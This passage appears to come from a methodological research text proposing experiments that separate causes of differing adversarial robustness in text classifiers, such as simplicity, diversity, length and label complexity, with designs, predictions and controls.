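To test robustness, researchers could simplify the texts in a labelled dataset, train one classifier on the original texts and another on the simplified ones, and attack both classifiers on both versions of the test set. If training on simplified texts helps, the classifier trained on them should do better on both test sets. If simplified texts are harder to attack, both classifiers should do better on the simplified test set. If only familiarity matters, each classifier should do best on the kind of text it was trained on. If only the complexity of the task matters, the results should not differ, because both versions have the same labels.

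However, simplification also changes other properties of a text. In Velasco and Roque's data, it nearly halved the number of distinct words, from 5.23 to 2.76 million, and shortened the texts by about 8%. It can also remove cues. One original paragraph calls someone's comments "inappropriate and out of line", while the simplified version keeps only "inappropriate", which leaves an attacker one word to replace instead of two expressions.

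Simplification can also lose meaning. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) had people answer comprehension questions about simplified texts. Even with the best supervised system, at least 14% of the questions were unanswerable. Anschütz and colleagues assumed in their consistency tests that simplified texts keep their labels, but an experiment on robustness would need people to check that they do.

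The experiment would also need a third version of each text, reworded by the same language model but not simplified. Otherwise a difference could come from machine-written style rather than simplification. Velasco and Roque took two precautions that would be useful here. They rewrote one paragraph at a time, because the model tended to summarise longer documents, and they removed paragraphs from both collections if their length had changed too much.

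### Equal training sets with more or less variety

To test the effect of diversity, researchers could draw two training sets of the same size from one corpus, one repetitive and one varied, train a classifier on each, and attack both classifiers on the same test texts. They would measure variety separately for each label and keep text length, word frequency and the balance of labels the same in both sets. Because the test texts are identical, their length and the attack's bad synonyms should affect both classifiers about equally.

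Experiments should repeat the comparison at several dataset sizes, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 texts. If a model needs several examples of each wording, variety should make the smallest sets harder to defend and the largest sets easier. If variety always favours the attacker, it should make sets of every size harder to defend.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) shows how to control for size. It replaced the words that carried the sentiment in training reviews to produce reviews with the opposite verdict, added these to the training set, then cut the enlarged set back to its original size. On one set of IMDB reviews, accuracy on test reviews with reversed verdicts rose from 61.5% to 80.3%. Cutting the set changed accuracy by at most four points, so its larger size did not explain the gain. But accuracy on the original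 reviews fell from 81.6% to 68.9%, and the paper did not test a synonym attack. The experiment with deliberately repetitive and varied sets is still a proposal.

The way texts are selected could easily confound this experiment. A program that selects unusual texts will also pick up mislabelled ones, sarcasm and fragments, while a repetitive set may consist mostly of short, obvious verdicts. Part of the apparent effect of diversity would then come from label noise or simplicity. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of labels from each set, and should discard near-duplicate texts.

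### Texts of equal length

Researchers can make texts equally long by cutting long ones or padding short ones. The two methods may produce different results, as they do for images.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds no information. The paper proves that doubling an image's width and height this way doubles the total change needed to fool every possible classifier, in proportion to the size of the image vector. Adversarially trained classifiers roughly matched this prediction, but ordinary classifiers became much easier to fool. The extra vulnerability therefore came from ordinary training, and adversarial training removed it.

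Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank large images, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. They trained 192 networks, with and without defences, on three datasets at four sizes. As image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. These figures are for the most robust network at each size, so the defences did not remove the effect here.

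Researchers could add neutral sentences to news items or cut film reviews to 43 words, the average length in AG News. If length causes the difference between IMDB and AG News, the difference should disappear when the texts are equally long. Under the other explanations, it should remain. Researchers could also attack the padded texts twice, once allowing changes to the padding and once forbidding them. If long texts are vulnerable because they offer more words to replace, padding should increase vulnerability only when the attacker can change it.

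This experiment has not been run in full. Li, Zhou and colleagues grouped IMDB reviews by length and found longer ones more vulnerable under most defences, but long reviews may also contain more mixed opinions. If reviews are cut, 43 words from the middle may contain only a summary of the plot. People would have to relabel the extracts, and keeping only those with a clear verdict would make the dataset simpler. With padding, a model might learn to recognise and ignore the added sentences, so they should vary in wording and position.

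### Generated languages

In a generated language, researchers can choose the vocabulary, the synonyms and the rule for the label. The Random Hierarchy Model, from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023), is a suitable starting point. Each label can produce any of $m$ short sequences of high-level features, which are a little like the ideas in a text. Each feature can produce any of $m$ sequences of lower-level features, and this repeats through $L$ levels down to the symbols that the network reads. The $m$ alternatives at each step are exact synonyms.

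They found that deep networks need about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

training examples to learn a task with $n_c$ labels, whatever the size of the vocabulary. With eight labels, three levels and four synonyms, that is 512 examples. With eight synonyms it is 4,096. Variety of expression therefore raises the need for data steeply, but a larger vocabulary alone does not.

Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much a network's internal representation changes when synonyms are swapped at random, relative to how much it differs between unrelated texts. This sensitivity dropped at about the same number of examples as the network needed to learn the task. A network that is insensitive to random swaps could still be vulnerable to an attack that searches for the worst synonyms, so the experiment still needs to be run with such an attack.

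The model has no separate setting for the sensitivity of the label rule, but a simpler language could provide one. Each text would say whether each of five facts is true or false, using one of $m$ synonymous phrases for each fact. The label would depend on the majority or the parity of the facts, like the five-bit functions discussed earlier. The number of phrases would set the diversity, and their frequency in training would set how plain the language is.

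If an attacker finds a phrase that makes the model misread any one fact, the model's answer changes for every text under parity but for only 62.5% of texts under majority, just as when one bit is flipped. The complexity hypothesis therefore makes a numerical prediction. The attacker only swaps exact synonyms, so the correct label never changes. This language shares that advantage with the synthetic tasks of Howe and colleagues.

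The results may apply only to the generated language. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), which still uses the Random Hierarchy Model, lists a fixed grammatical structure and random rules among its simplifying assumptions. Real synonyms differ in tone and meaning, and most text classifiers start from a pretrained model. An effect found in the generated language could also occur in film reviews, but researchers would have to test for it there.

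### A regression over many datasets

The remaining design uses real datasets and separates the differences within a corpus from those between corpora. Suppose that $y_{ij}$ is the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers on training set $i$ from corpus $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is a property of that set, such as its number of distinct words. The regression is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_W (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \beta_B\, \bar{x}_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

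Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average of the property in corpus $j$, $u_j$ covers everything else the sets from that corpus have in common, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta_W$ measures whether more varied samples from the same corpus are easier to defend, and $\beta_B$ measures whether samples from more varied corpora are easier to defend. If only $\beta_B$ differs from zero, the cause may be some other difference between the corpora.

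Dang and colleagues did not report this separation, and their nine corpora would be too few to estimate $\beta_B$ reliably. An experiment would need about 29 corpora to have an 80% chance of detecting a between-corpus correlation of 0.5. Amazon and Yelp reviews should not count as entirely separate, so it would help to also group the corpora by type of text.

Random samples from one corpus may be too similar to estimate $\beta_W$ well, so researchers should choose samples that differ in variety, plainness or length. Even then, a regression cannot separate the effects of properties that always change together.

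### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "gap" means a difference in the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers, and "easier" and "harder" mean easier and harder to defend. Each row assumes that its cause is the only one.

| Cause | Same texts, different labels | Simplified texts | More or less varied training sets | Equal length | Generated language | Regression within corpora |
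|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic simplicity | no gap | simplified texts easier | no gap | gaps between datasets remain | common phrases easier | plainer samples easier |
| Diversity of expression | gap follows the number of wordings per label | gap only if variety changes too | gap, which may reverse with size | gaps remain | more synonyms harder if data are scarce | recovery changes with variety |
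| Semantic task complexity | product type easiest, stars hardest | no gap | no gap | gaps remain | parity harder than majority | samples with more sensitive labels harder |
| Text length | no gap | gap vanishes at equal length | no gap | gaps vanish | gap only if length varies | only length matters |
| Number of labels | gap vanishes with equal numbers | no gap | no gap | gaps remain | gap only if the number varies | gap only if labels are merged |
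| Sample size | no gap | no gap | no gap at equal size | gaps remain | gap vanishes with enough data | larger samples easier |
| Label noise | gap follows disagreement between people | gap only if rewriting blurs labels | gap vanishes with checked labels | gaps remain | no gap | noisier samples harder |
| Label-changing edits | gap vanishes after human checks | gap vanishes after human checks | no gap | gaps vanish after human checks | no gap | effect vanishes after human checks |
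| Attack settings | gap changes with the attack | gap changes with the attack | gap changes with the attack | gaps vanish under equal limits | no gap if the attack tries every version | effect changes with the attack |

No column separates all the causes. Equal length, for example, distinguishes length from the three main hypotheses but not these from each other.

### Three properties at once

Changing one property at a time can also mislead if the effect of that property depends on another. A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination. Two versions each of language, diversity and label rule give eight datasets. The table shows invented accuracies under attack, in per cent, for a defended model on each dataset. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and accuracy under attack without the defence is 10% in all eight cases.

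| Language | Diversity | Easy label rule | Hard label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | low | 70 | 50 |
| Simple | high | 78 | 44 |
| Complex | low | 62 | 46 |
| Complex | high | 74 | 36 |

The main effect of a property is the difference between two averages of four datasets each:

- **Language:** simple averages (70 + 78 + 50 + 44) / 4 = 60.5 and complex (62 + 74 + 46 + 36) / 4 = 54.5, so simple language adds 6 points.
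- **Diversity:** high averages 58 and low 57, so high diversity adds 1 point.
- **Label rule:** easy averages 71 and hard 44, so a hard rule costs 27 points.

Diversity seems not to matter, but this is an accident of averaging. With the easy rule, high diversity adds 8 points in simple language and 12 in complex language, or 10 on average. With the hard rule, it costs 6 and 10 points, or 8 on average. The interaction between diversity and the label rule is the difference between these two effects, 10 − (−8) = 18 points. (Some textbooks halve this number.)

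Three separate experiments, each changing one property of the simple, low-diversity, easy dataset, would have missed this. They would have shown that complex language subtracts 8 points, high diversity adds 8 and a hard rule subtracts 20. Adding these up predicts 70 − 8 + 8 − 20 = 50% for the dataset with all three properties, but the table shows 36%.

If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs per dataset give a standard error of about 0.9 points for each main effect and 1.9 for the interaction. The interaction would then be clear, but the 1-point effect of diversity could be due to chance. More runs would make the result more certain only for this corpus, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other corpora to generalise.

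### Controls

Every comparison should give the attacker equally large perturbation sets. The rules should fix the number of replaceable words, the number of substitutes for each and the maximum number of changes, rather than set a percentage limit. With ten replaceable words, five substitutes for each and at most two changes, as in the earlier example, each text has 1,176 versions. A program can try them all, which takes about 1.2 million queries for 1,000 texts. This gives the exact accuracy against the perturbation set, regardless of how well an attack searches. The substitutes should also be about equally common and equally close in meaning to the original words in both conditions, since sets of the same size can still differ in strength.

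Human raters who don't know which condition a text comes from should then check the labels. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), independent raters judged the sentiment and naturalness of both original and attacked reviews, aiming for three ratings per text. Checking 200 texts from each of the eight datasets above in the same way would take 4,800 ratings. At the 2021 study's rate of £1.50 for 30 texts, that would cost £240 plus fees, though inference pairs would take longer to judge.

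Clean accuracy should match as well, because a poor classifier can look robust. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, came close to this when they varied the contrast of MNIST images, with clean accuracies between 97.97% and 98.44% across three models. Without a defence, the low-contrast model still did 7 to 8 points worse than the others under the weakest attacks. Matching was harder when they changed the size of CIFAR-10 images. Models trained from scratch did not exceed 65% accuracy, so they started from a model trained on the original size, and this starting point may have affected robustness.

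Where accuracy can't be matched, experiments can count how often an attack changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. For CIFAR-10 at $p = 16$, Ding and colleagues' defended model gave the correct answer under attack for 79.4% of images. The attack left its answer unchanged for 98.4%, so nearly all its errors were mistakes it also made without the attack.

Each experiment also needs several attacks and several training runs. In Pan and Zufelt's tests of compression defences, which smooth an image before classification, accuracy under most attacks fell as the permitted change to the image grew, but under DeepFool it stayed almost the same. For text, at least one attack should take its substitutes from a different source than the others, and at least one should not have been used in developing the defence.

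Finally, researchers should report results both with and without a defence. Without one, Pan and Zufelt found that small MNIST images were more robust than large ones in all but one case. With compression defences, large images were usually more robust when the attacker could make only small changes, but small images were often more robust when larger changes were possible. An experiment in only one of these settings would have shown a clear effect of image size, but the direction of that effect would have depended on the setting.
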